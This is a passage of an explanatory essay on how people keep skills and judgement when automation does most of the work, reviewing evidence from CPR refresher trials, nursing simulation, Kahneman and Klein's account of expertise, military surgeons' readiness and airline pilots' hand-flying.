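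People rarely get to practise some skills in real work. Many nurses, for example, rarely perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a rescuer pumps the chest and gives breaths to someone whose heart has stopped. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, enrolled 475 nursing students, and only 13 reported performing CPR in an actual cardiac arrest during the study. Almost everything these students retained must have come from training.

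The American Heart Association notes that CPR skills often decline within three months of a course, while traditional programmes retrain people only every one or two years. Researchers have therefore tested refreshers, which are short practice sessions that restore or maintain a skill. The review *Basic Life Support Training Methods for Health Science Students* describes a trial of 606 nursing students in which one group practised on a manikin for six minutes a month and the other did not practise. Over a year, the students who practised maintained the depth of their compressions and the amount of air they delivered, while both fell among those who did not.

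*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a trial of how often people need such sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 167 participants, whom Oermann and colleagues identify as nurses, to practise every month or every three, six or twelve months. In each session they performed CPR on a manikin for two minutes, with a display and a coach to correct them, and had up to three attempts to reach an "excellent" standard. The standard required at least 90 percent of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released between them.

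After a year, 58 percent of the nurses who practised monthly could reach that standard, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months, 21 percent of those who practised every six months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year. The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others. This is good evidence that drills can keep up a physical skill without real cases. But people may need them often, since even with monthly practice 42 percent of the nurses fell short of the strict standard.

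Other trials of longer gaps have had conflicting results. Oermann and colleagues found that students who practised every three months had better compressions after a year than those who practised every six, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between the same two intervals and suggested that six months might be enough. The trials tested different people and used different standards, and a schedule may be enough to meet one standard but not another.

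Even within this one skill, some parts fade faster than others. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of research on retraining staff in CPR for children, describes a Canadian study of 194 doctors and nurses. Straight after training, 97 percent met the target for compression rate, but one to three months later only 66 percent did. The share who met the target for depth fell only from 99 to 96 percent, so a test of depth alone would have found almost no decay.

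The American Heart Association reports that attendance fell in one study as sessions became more frequent. If an employer chose monthly practice because it worked best in a trial, many of its staff might stop attending.

### From the manikin to the patient

All the CPR results so far come from tests on manikins. They show that drills maintain performance in drills, but a competence rule needs evidence of performance on the job. The review of CPR for children describes one study that also measured what staff did in real resuscitations. Over the study period, their practice scores rose from 84 to 96 percent on child manikins and from about 92 to 95 percent on infant manikins, but the depth of their compressions on actual patients did not improve.

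The American Heart Association likewise says that skills from training do not consistently carry over to real emergencies. But it also cites an observational study of newborn resuscitation in which staff began practicing for three to five minutes a week. Their clinical performance improved and fewer infants died. If the sessions caused these changes, the study is the best evidence that short drills work in real emergencies. It had no randomly assigned comparison group, though, so the researchers could not rule out that other improvements in care over the same period explained the results.

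Defenders of drills can point out that a hospital cannot arrange for every nurse to treat a cardiac arrest each month. For rare events like this, the realistic choice is between drills and no practice, and drills do well in that comparison.

Nuclear power is the most extreme case. No plant can stage a reactor accident for practice, so operators rehearse accidents on simulators that reproduce the control room. The industry's reliance on these drills for its most dangerous task shows that it trusts them, but serious accidents are too rare for anyone to compare crews who have drilled with crews who have not.

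Operators also learn between drills, because they work their shifts in a real control room and see how the plant normally behaves. Bainbridge thought operators needed this current knowledge as well as skill. If an automated system ran the plant and people came in only for drills, the drills would have to supply that knowledge too, and we can't tell from present nuclear practice whether they could.

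### When to hold refreshers

If drills are to maintain a skill, their timing matters as well as their number. ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, includes a simple formula for how strong a memory is after several practice sessions:

B = ln(Σ t^−0.5)

Here t is the number of days since a session, and t^−0.5 is one divided by the square root of t. A session four days ago contributes 1/2, and a session 100 days ago contributes 1/10. B, the strength of the memory, is the natural logarithm of the sum of these contributions. B is often negative, but this doesn't matter because its values are only compared with each other. Each session's contribution shrinks quickly at first and then slowly, which is also how Wijlens's novices lost their control skills.

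Suppose an employer can afford four sessions a year. It could hold all four on one day or one every three months. The fair time to compare the two plans is just before the next session, when people's skills are weakest. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Four sessions | Age of each in days | Sum of t^−0.5 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, a year ago | 365, 365, 365, 365 | 0.209 | −1.56 |
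| Spread over the year | 365, 274, 183, 91 | 0.292 | −1.23 |
| Together, three months ago | 91, 91, 91, 91 | 0.419 | −0.87 |

Spreading the sessions out raises the sum by about 39 percent for the same amount of training. Four sessions on a single day would produce the same sum only if they had been held about 188 days ago instead of 365.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which ranks four sessions crammed into one day three months ago above four sessions spread over the year. In this calculation, spreading sessions out helps only by making some of them more recent. Experiments show that spacing also has a benefit of its own, and Pavlik and Anderson point out in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect* that the standard model has no mechanism to produce it.

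They repaired the model by letting the rate of decay vary from session to session, depending on how strong the memory already was. The benefit of a session fades quickly if the memory is still fresh and lasts longer if some forgetting has already happened. In Pavlik and Anderson's *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, people learned Japanese words with their English meanings, and spacing out the practice helped more when the final test was later. Remembering word pairs is very different from flying an aircraft, so the formula is a rough guide to scheduling and cannot predict how much of a job skill someone will keep.

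Experiments on resuscitation show that spacing out training improves some parts of the skill but not all. *A randomized education trial of spaced versus massed instruction* (2019) compared emergency medical staff who took a course on resuscitating children in four weekly sessions with staff who took it on two consecutive days. According to the American Heart Association's summary, the weekly group was better three months later at ventilating an infant and at inserting a needle into bone to give drugs, but the two groups did equally well at chest compressions.

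Oermann and colleagues found a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering for longer. Their students first had four training sessions, spaced either one or seven days apart (short gaps) or 30 or 90 days apart (long gaps). The short-gap students had better compression scores after these sessions, but their scores had fallen by 0.44 standard deviations three months later. The long-gap students' scores did not change significantly. Oermann and colleagues suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then lengthening the gaps.

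They also tested a program that set a schedule for each student. It used the student's past scores to predict when the quality of their compressions would drop to the pass mark of 75 out of 100, and booked the next session for that day. Most of the gaps between sessions were close to either the minimum of seven days or the maximum of six months. After a year, students on these personal schedules scored about as well on average as those who practised every three months, and their scores varied less.

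Some people may therefore need to practise almost every week to stay above a pass mark that others can maintain with two sessions a year. An employer that gave everyone the same schedule would let some people fall below standard and waste the time of others. The evidence for personal schedules is still limited. Only 225 of the 475 students finished the study, as most of the others graduated before it ended, and Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded it.

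### Simulation in place of real patients

The largest trial of replacing real work with simulation was in nursing education. In *The NCSBN National Simulation Study*, conducted for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, Hayden, Smiley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned new students at ten US nursing programmes either to the usual training with patients or to training in which simulation replaced up to half of the clinical hours.

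By the end of their programmes, the groups had comparable results. Hayden and colleagues then followed the graduates into their first jobs and asked their managers to rate their overall competence and readiness for practice. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups after six weeks, three months or six months.

This study, which defenders of simulators often cite, is about how people learn skills. Its subjects were nursing students, who all worked with real patients once they had qualified. The study did not test whether a nurse who has stopped treating patients can stay competent through simulation. By the six-month ratings, the graduates had also done half a year of real work, which could have closed any gap their training had left.

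Every student in the study also still spent at least half of the usual clinical hours with patients, and those hours may have supplied something that simulation did not. If so, the result fits the view that people need less real work than usual at least as well as it fits the view that they need none. It does refute the claim that every hour with real patients is irreplaceable, at least for people learning the job.

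### The objection about judgement

Nearly all of this evidence concerns procedures. Flying a holding pattern and giving chest compressions both have a known correct form, and an instructor or a sensor can immediately check whether someone is using it. Critics of simulators can therefore accept every result above and still deny that drills preserve judgement.

Defenders reply that judgement, like handling, needs practice and feedback, and that live work is even worse for building judgement than for building handling skills. Difficult cases are rare, and their results come late or never. A simulation can present a dozen patients who are quietly getting worse, each in a different way, and show the nurse within minutes which signs she missed. On a real ward she might meet one such patient in a month and never learn whether acting sooner would have helped.

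Some evidence supports this reply. A literature review from NCSBN describes an earlier review by Fisher and King of eighteen studies in which students used simulation to prepare for deteriorating patients. The students' clinical judgement generally improved, along with their confidence, knowledge and competence. Caring for such patients tests judgement because it requires noticing that a patient is in trouble and deciding when to act. But these were students again, so the finding shows that simulation can help build judgement and is little evidence of whether it preserves an experienced nurse's judgement.

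A trial with working professionals comes closer. As the American Heart Association describes it, paediatric nurses and respiratory therapists renewing their advanced life support certificates took either six sessions over six months or a single day of training. Clinical performance scores improved in the group with six sessions, and both groups improved about equally in teamwork. Managing a critically ill child involves choosing treatments as well as carrying them out, so the scores probably reflected some judgement. But the choices in such courses largely follow set guidelines, so they are closer to procedure than to the cases the critics have in mind.

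Arthur and colleagues describe simulated command tasks in which people lost little skill over eight weeks, which suggests that decision-making may not need much upkeep in the short term. But those people learned the task and were tested on it in the same simulator, so their results cannot show how well they would have made real decisions. None of these studies examined judgement the way the Illinois trial examined instrument flying, by giving experienced people different kinds of practice and then testing them on the real task.

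The case for simulators is therefore much stronger for procedures than for judgement, where it depends mainly on the argument about feedback. That argument works only if the simulation's feedback is correct. Correct feedback is easy to give on a holding pattern, because the right track is known. In a judgement exercise, someone has to decide the right answer in advance, and the trainee will learn that person's view of the case, including any mistakes in it.

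Using old cases with known outcomes avoids some of this difficulty. Loan officers who practised on a bank's past applications could learn at once which borrowers had repaid, instead of waiting years. But the bank knows the outcome only for the loans it granted, so officers cannot learn from its files to recognise good borrowers whom it wrongly turned away.

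## The case that judgement needs real decisions

The gap in the bank's files is part of a wider problem with simulation. Designers can put into an exercise only what they know about the work, and experts often know things that nobody has written down. Critics of simulators therefore argue that people keep their judgement only by deciding real cases and learning how they turned out.

### Cues that nobody has written down

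The main theoretical support for this view comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's quick judgement is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer.

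They concluded that people develop this kind of skill only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, which they call high validity. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets the first condition because a building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Picking shares doesn't, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

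Klein and his colleagues found that experienced fire commanders under time pressure usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. The researchers had expected them to compare two options. The commanders could work this way because they had built up a large stock of patterns over more than a decade.

The most useful example for critics of simulators is a 1993 study of neonatal intensive care nurses, which Kahneman and Klein describe. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

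Anyone who built a simulator of sick newborns before that study would have had to rely on the literature, so the simulated infants would have lacked some of the signs that the nurses used. If the designer had filled the gaps with what was known about adults, a few signs would have been misleading, and quick, clear feedback would have taught nurses to misread infants. On the ward, a nurse could learn a cue that nobody had named, because real infants showed it.

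Live work also gives people a chance to learn base rates, meaning how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose that 90 percent of patients who are about to deteriorate show a certain sign, but so do 10 percent of stable patients. If half the patients in an exercise deteriorate, a patient with the sign has a 90 percent chance of being in trouble:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

On a ward where one patient in fifty deteriorates, the same sign means a chance of only about 16 percent:

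0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

The figures are invented, but any exercise that concentrates on difficult cases has this effect. A nurse who practised only this way might raise far too many alarms. The designers could make 49 of every 50 simulated patients stable, but they would then lose the main advantage of simulation, packing many difficult cases into a short session.

Odd cases are also hard to simulate. A designer can include only those that someone has thought of, and Bainbridge similarly said that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. This matters because Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise. People who see hundreds of ordinary cases also learn how much they vary, which helps them recognise a truly strange one.

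Simulations of other people depend on the designer's idea of how those people behave. An actor playing a borrower can follow a script, but real borrowers find out what loan officers look for and adjust their applications. An application that would have been reassuring five years ago may now be a sign of coaching.

### How far the theory supports the critics

Kahneman and Klein credit the fire commanders' skill to "both real and virtual experience", so they do not claim that experience has to be real. They think the commanders had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought. The neonatal study also supports the other side, because researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and then created a course that taught new nurses to recognise them. Once someone has identified a cue, a simulator can include it. The critics' argument therefore applies only to cues that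 nobody has yet identified, and it is hard to say how many there are or how much they matter.

The theory is also about how people acquire intuition, not what they must do to keep it. A nurse who learned the cues on a ward might remember them for years, or need only an occasional reminder. Practice on simulated infants that lacked the cues could be worse for her than no practice, but nobody has shown this.

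People can work on real cases and still not learn base rates. Kahneman and Klein note that the psychologist Paul Meehl blamed clinicians' poor predictions partly on their consistent neglect of base rates, even though these clinicians regularly saw real patients.

For some jobs, the theory counts against giving people real decisions at all. Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms should replace loan officers, for example, and that they have already made lending fairer, faster and cheaper. Few borrowers default, so it is hard to predict which ones will. If Kahneman and Klein are right, loan officers who decided more real applications would gain experience but not much skill. A participation rule for lending would then need some other justification, such as Kulveit and colleagues' concern about human influence.

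### When scenarios go out of date

The critics' second argument is that exercises go out of date after people have left the live job. Imagine that an AI system takes over the running of a power grid, and the last human operators write a set of exercises before they go. At first the exercises match the grid well. Over the next ten years, engineers add batteries and solar farms, customers change when they use electricity, and the AI system starts to balance supply in ways no operator ever tried. The exercises no longer match the grid, and nobody left on the staff has run it in its current form.

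Tests for skill decay would not reveal this problem, because they would be as out of date as the training. Staff might practise every month and score well for years. Newcomers would learn from colleagues who knew the job only through the exercises, so mistakes in the scenarios could pass unnoticed from one group of staff to the next.

Kahneman and Klein identify a similar weakness in algorithms. They say that an algorithm is suitable only where changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and that people must keep watch for such changes. A set of training scenarios is also a fixed description of the work, so someone who knows how the work has changed needs to check it too.

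This argument is a prediction with little direct evidence, because hardly any occupation has stopped doing all its real work while still training for it. Nuclear operators come closest, but they still run the plant every day, so they can tell when the simulator no longer matches it.

Defenders of simulators reasonably reply that the automated system can supply the scenarios. A modern system can log every reading and action, so an unusual event on Monday could become an exercise on Friday. Logs come from real cases, so a random selection would have the right base rates and include oddities that no designer would have invented. The logs could even contain cues that nobody has identified, as long as the sensors picked them up.

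A log of heart rates and temperatures, however, would leave out anything the neonatal nurses noticed by looking at an infant or handling it. Engineers choose what to record based on what they already think is important. Cameras and microphones would capture much more, so this gap may shrink.

Logs also leave out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The bank's refused loans are one example of this problem. If the system cut power to one district and a trainee chooses to cut power to another, the log doesn't show how the grid would have responded. The exercise needs a model to predict the response, and the model contains only the relationships that its designers knew or could estimate from past data.

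Someone also has to judge whether the system handled each logged case well. If nobody on the staff has done the job, the obvious standard is whatever the system did. Trainees would then get good marks for agreeing with the system, although one reason to keep them skilled is so that they notice when it is wrong. This is less of a problem when the outcome is clear, since anyone can recognise a power cut. But in many cases the outcome is acceptable, and the assessor has to judge whether a better choice was available.

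An organisation could deal with most of this by keeping a few people in live work and having them write and check the scenarios for everyone else. The argument therefore supports having some people in each occupation continue to make real decisions, but it doesn't show that everyone who might have to take over must do so.

### Military surgeons between wars

Critics can also point to organisations that have good reason to rely on simulation but still look for real cases. The US military is the best-documented example. Its surgeons must be ready to treat mass casualties, but they see very few patients with such injuries in peacetime.

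Senator Roger Wicker described the "peacetime effect" at a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Stabilizing the Military Health System to Prepare for Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2025). Between wars, military medical teams treat ordinary illnesses and their combat skills erode, so they are unprepared when the next war starts and people die unnecessarily. The military has a high standard to lose. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who had operated on casualties, told the committee that the death rate among the injured over the previous twenty years had been the lowest ever seen in a conflict.

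The military tracks surgeons' readiness by giving them points for each operation they perform, and they have to reach a threshold each year. The measure is called KSA, for knowledge, skills and abilities. The totals in *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues, 2023) work out at about 146 points for removing an appendix, 114 for removing a gall bladder and 67 for repairing a groin hernia.

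Few military surgeons reach the threshold. The share of military general surgeons who met it fell from 17 percent in 2015 to 10 percent in 2019, according to Army Times' *Military medical system unprepared for future conflict, experts say* (2025). Over the same years, the number of operations that earn points at military hospitals fell by 25 percent, according to a study by Dalton and colleagues cited in *Practice patterns of hepatobiliary surgery within the military*. Schoenfeld and colleagues found a further drop during the COVID-19 pandemic. From March to September 2020, surgeons at military hospitals earned 36 percent fewer points for the procedures studied than in the same months of the previous three years. *Two of Forty-Six* (2026) cites a study in which only 2 of 46 active-duty neurosurgeons met the annual threshold.

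Jeremy Cannon, a trauma surgeon who testified at the 2025 hearing, warned that one in four people with survivable injuries would die in a major war because the system was unprepared. This is one expert's forecast for the whole medical system, so we cannot infer from it how many deaths would result from surgeons' lack of practice.

The military has responded by forming partnerships in which its medical teams work in civilian trauma centres and treat injuries that resemble battlefield wounds, according to GAO's *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Some military hospitals also take civilian emergency patients. The military needs these arrangements because it had only one trauma centre of its own at the highest level at the end of 2025. But staff who work at a civilian hospital are not available to treat patients at a military one.

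The military also uses substitutes. The Defense Health Agency (2026), which manages military hospitals, divides its readiness programme into clinical work, knowledge tests, and skills courses for trauma procedures that surgeons rarely perform. Critics argue that if courses and simulators were enough, the military could order its surgeons to attend them instead of arranging real operations elsewhere.

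### What the military example can prove

The readiness figures are based on KSA points, which surgeons earn by operating on patients, so a surgeon who had kept up every skill in a simulator would still miss the threshold. The fall to 10 percent shows that few surgeons get as much live work as the military thinks they need, not that the other 90 percent have lost their skill. The direct evidence on how surgeons perform after time away is mostly opinion. Schoenfeld and colleagues also point out that the scores leave out operations performed off duty or in civilian partnerships, so some surgeons get more practice than their scores suggest.

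The military also has not shown that the partnerships work. GAO found that the Defense Health Agency did not know how many partnerships existed and that the army, navy and air force had not fully assessed what theirs contributed to readiness. GAO also says that the Defense Department lacks sufficient measures of its medical staff's clinical readiness. According to the news site Task & Purpose, an inspector general found that the army and navy did not consistently assign staff to the hospitals and partnerships that offered the most practice. The military's behaviour is therefore evidence of what its medical leaders believe, and they may have other motives too, since GAO notes that one type of partnership can save money by avoiding some professional fees.

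The example is also weak evidence about judgement in particular. A trauma surgeon has to decide whether to operate and what to repair first, but also has to stop bleeding by hand in living tissue, which a simulator may imitate poorly. KSA points do not separate judgement from manual skill. Surgeons might need real patients mainly to maintain their manual skills, in which case better simulators could eventually replace those patients.

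In peacetime, even real surgery is a substitute for treating battlefield casualties. The military relies on appendectomies and civilian injuries, and hopes that the skill carries over. Its planners seem to care about how closely the practice resembles the wartime task. Real patients are better than a simulator in many respects, but a good exercise may prepare a surgeon better for some parts of a mass-casualty event than a civilian ward with plenty of staff and blood.

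### Experienced doctors who perform worse

Doctors with the longest careers are often not among the best, which suggests that making real decisions is not enough to keep judgement sharp. In *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 59 articles that related doctors' performance to their age or years in practice. Of the 62 sets of results in these articles, 32 showed longer-serving doctors doing worse on everything measured, and 13 showed them doing worse on some things and no differently on the rest. Only one showed them doing better on everything.

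| What researchers measured | Sets of results | Worse with experience on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' outcomes | 7 | 4 |

The strongest of the studies on outcomes followed 39,007 heart attack patients and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. Deaths rose by 0.5 percent for every year since the doctor had graduated, after allowing for how ill the patients were, the doctor's specialty and how many patients the doctor saw.

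Choudhry and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that doctors acquire a "toolkit" in training and do not regularly update it. Their daily work apparently did not correct this. A doctor who fails to prescribe a drug that slightly improves survival will see most patients recover anyway, and cannot tell which of those who died would have lived with the drug. Only a trial with many patients can reveal the difference, so the doctor makes thousands of real decisions and gets almost no useful feedback on whether to prescribe the drug.

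Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Every new case made him more confident. Psychologists call such an environment "wicked" because people learn the wrong lesson from their experience in it.

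The review is weaker evidence against the critics than its totals suggest, because it mostly measured knowledge and adherence to current standards, which favour recent graduates. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledged that longer-serving doctors might have better judgement in complex cases, and said that nobody had rigorously assessed this. The results might also reflect generational differences, since younger doctors trained when medicine had begun to rely more heavily on trials and guidelines. The studies also compared practising doctors with one another, so they cannot show how much worse an older doctor would have been after ten years of using simulators without seeing patients.

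*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 17 studies, found instead that patients of older surgeons were generally less likely to die. In non-surgical care, the limited evidence favoured younger doctors. Feedback could explain the difference, because a surgeon often learns within days whether an operation has gone wrong. But weaker surgeons may also stop operating earlier, which would make the older ones look better. Heybati and colleagues rated seven of the 17 studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias. Two earlier studies in Choudhry's review, on heart bypass and neck artery surgery, linked longer careers to higher mortality.

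The number of cases someone handles may matter more than the length of their career. *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a review of 57 studies of surgeons. Of these, 44 linked more operations to better results for patients, while only 11 linked more years of experience to better results. Some found that more years stopped helping after a certain point. Good surgeons may attract more patients, so the link between operations and results does not prove that operating keeps surgeons skilled. Still, an employer checking whether staff are in practice would learn more from their recent cases than from their years of service.

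### Which parts of the case hold up

There is no good evidence that only real decisions can preserve judgement, because no study has compared real cases with simulations as ways of maintaining experienced people's judgement. The findings on doctors also show that real decisions are not enough by themselves. People need to learn how their decisions turned out, and when they can't learn this from a single case, they need results from many cases or training in what researchers have found.

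The claim that judgement needs real decisions is much more convincing when limited to work with reliable cues that experts cannot fully describe, such as nursing sick infants. Real cases in such work contain information that a simulation may lack. Beginners who train only on simulations are therefore likely to miss something, while people who already have the skill are at less risk, at least until the work changes.

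The real experience also has to be in the relevant task. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. An auditor who made real decisions only about receivables could satisfy a participation rule and still be unable to catch a fraud that the machine missed.

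Much of the critics' argument, however, is that people need to see real cases, and they can do that without making the decisions. A nurse who made parallel decisions, judging real infants before she saw the machine's answer, would meet the same cues and base rates as a nurse in charge, and would also learn which infants turned out to be infected. This practice would address most of the objections to simulators, even if her judgement never took effect.

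A clinician who watches a machine make treatment decisions can't always learn from the outcomes whether her own choices would have been right. If the machine treats an infant she would have left alone, she can't find out whether the infant would have recovered without treatment. Fire commanders face the same limit, since they learn how a fire responds to a tactic only when someone tries it. People may also choose differently when the consequences are real, though that is a separate question. For diagnosis, then, the case supports regular contact with real patients and their outcomes more strongly than authority over their care. The case for making real decisions is stronger where the skill lies in choosing an action and seeing its effects.

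## The case for a small share of real work

Even if a nurse has to judge real infants to keep her skill, she may not have to judge all of them. The third view is that people can leave most of the work to a machine and stay competent by handling a small number of real cases and practicing for emergencies in simulators. This would answer the main objection to each of the other two views. Real cases would contain cues that no designer has written down, and they would change as the work changed. Simulators would let people practice handling failures that seldom happen in real work.

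To arrange this, an organisation can turn the machine off part of the time, or have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It can also hide test cases among the live ones, or assign people certain tasks purely to keep them in practice.

| Arrangement | Does the person's decision take effect? | What feedback comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-off period | Yes | The real outcome, as soon as the work shows it |
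| Parallel decision | Only if the organisation chooses to use it | The machine's answer at once, and the outcome later if someone records it |
| Hidden test case | Yes on real cases, no on test cases | The correct answer at once, on test cases only |
| Task assigned for practice | Yes | The real outcome, and a reviewer's comments if there is a reviewer |

### Turning the machine off

Airline pilots already practise this way. On a suitable flight, usually in good weather and light traffic, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies part of the climb or approach by hand. The instruments show within seconds whether the aircraft has strayed from its path or speed.

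Supporters of this practice argue that simulator sessions a few times a year are not enough. Airline pilots have regular simulator training, yet *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that their basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport licence.

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) examined whether recent hand-flying affects pilots' manual flying skills. Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot flew an instrument approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot or autothrottle. The runway did not appear, so the pilot then had to climb away. In the previous month, the pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches each, with a range from none to ten. Ebbatson counted an approach as manual only if the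 pilot had disconnected the autopilot by about the start of the final approach.

Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. Total hours had no detectable effect on any part of their performance. Ebbatson notes that poor speed control contributes to many manual-handling accidents. It also contributed to the Asiana crash.

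Recent practice did not measurably improve how closely the pilots followed the radio beams to the runway. Pilots with more recent practice did significantly better on 12 of the 74 measures that Ebbatson took from the flight recordings. Chance alone would produce about four such results, but this is only a rough guide because many of the measures overlap.

All the pilots had just passed their annual licence check in a simulator. If that session were enough to restore their handling skills, the differences between pilots who often flew by hand and those who rarely did should have largely disappeared. The differences remained, which is some evidence that practice on ordinary flights adds to what simulator checks provide.

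But pilots partly decide how often to hand-fly, and good pilots may do it more because they find it easy. Some pilots told Ebbatson they faced a "catch 22". If they left the automation on, their skills would fade, but if they turned it off, their workload would rise and the aircraft might stray outside its limits. The pilots who most need the practice may therefore avoid it.

Self-selection is less of a problem in Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), because how often an airline pilot lands depends mostly on the routes the airline flies with that type of aircraft. The rostering department of a European airline chose 126 pilots at random from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. A later analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar's *Stirring the Pot* (2018), describes the four groups:

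| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In a simulator, each pilot approached Munich in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot failed, as did the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than the short-haul pilots, although they had more flying hours at each rank. Recent practice predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

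The later analysis also found that 78 percent of short-haul pilots kept correcting small deviations from the vertical path, compared with 57 percent of long-haul pilots. The others tended to fly a smoother path and leave small deviations uncorrected.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume that pilots can control them with similar precision. But they acknowledge that the aircraft could explain part of the difference. Landings are also only a rough measure of hand-flying, since a pilot can leave the autopilot on for most of an approach.

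The result weakens the case that a very small share of real work is enough. The long-haul pilots made two to four real landings a month and flew less accurately than colleagues who made sixteen. They may still have flown well enough to be safe, but neither study identified the minimum practice a pilot needs.

Neither airline study compared hand-flying on real flights with the same amount of hand-flying in a simulator. The Illinois trial made that comparison for light aircraft, and the simulator groups did at least as well. The airline studies are therefore better evidence that practice has to be recent than that it has to be real. Ebbatson himself thought pilots could improve by practising demanding manoeuvres more often "either in flight or through simulation".

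US regulators have encouraged more hand-flying. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA's draft guidelines suggested more opportunities for it and cited persistent weaknesses in how crews managed automation. The final circular, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), covers manual flying alongside the management of automated systems, monitoring and control of the aircraft's energy. It recommends practices for airlines' procedures and training, but does not by itself require them to let pilots hand-fly a given share of flights.

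Airlines have a safety reason to be cautious about manual flying. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly a manual approach to East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. The pilot let the speed fall too far, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators concluded that the pilot's inadequate manual flying skill had contributed significantly to the accident. A pilot whose skills have already faded should probably regain them in a simulator before practising with passengers on board.

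### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

Parallel decisions avoid most of this danger because the machine can still control what happens. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans. The software withholds its answer until the radiologist has entered her final answer. It then shows her both and stores them so that someone can compare them with the eventual diagnosis. She answers first because, once she has seen the machine's answer, she cannot be sure what she would have concluded alone. It is less clear whether simply watching a machine decide counts as practice.

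The hospital could discard her answer, let it decide the case, or have a second doctor review the scan whenever she and the machine disagree. With a review, her mistakes would do little harm, but she could still change a patient's treatment when she was right.

The machine's answer is quick feedback but not always correct. Suppose that the question is whether a scan shows a tumour, that the radiologist is right 90 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 14 percent of scans:

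0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

The first part of that sum, 0.045, covers the cases where she is right and the machine is wrong, which are about a third of their disagreements. If she always treated the machine's answer as the truth, she would learn from about a third of her corrections to abandon a correct judgement.

Checking the disagreements against biopsies or later scans would solve much of this problem, and the hospital would have to follow up only 14 scans in every 100. It would still miss the cases in which both the person and the machine were wrong (0.1 × 0.05, or one scan in 200). There would probably be more of these in practice, because people and machines tend to find the same scans difficult. Some decisions can't be checked this way, such as a bank's machine refusing a loan.

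The argument that parallel decisions maintain skill rests on Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise rather than on trials. None of the studies described here had some experienced staff make parallel decisions for months and then tested whether they kept more of their skill than staff who had not. The method also saves no labour on the cases it covers, because the person still does the same work as before, alongside the machine.

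### Hiding test cases in live work

Airport baggage screening uses another method, called threat image projection. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide which ones need a search. The software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. It then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial if she flags the bag, or that she missed one if she lets it through.

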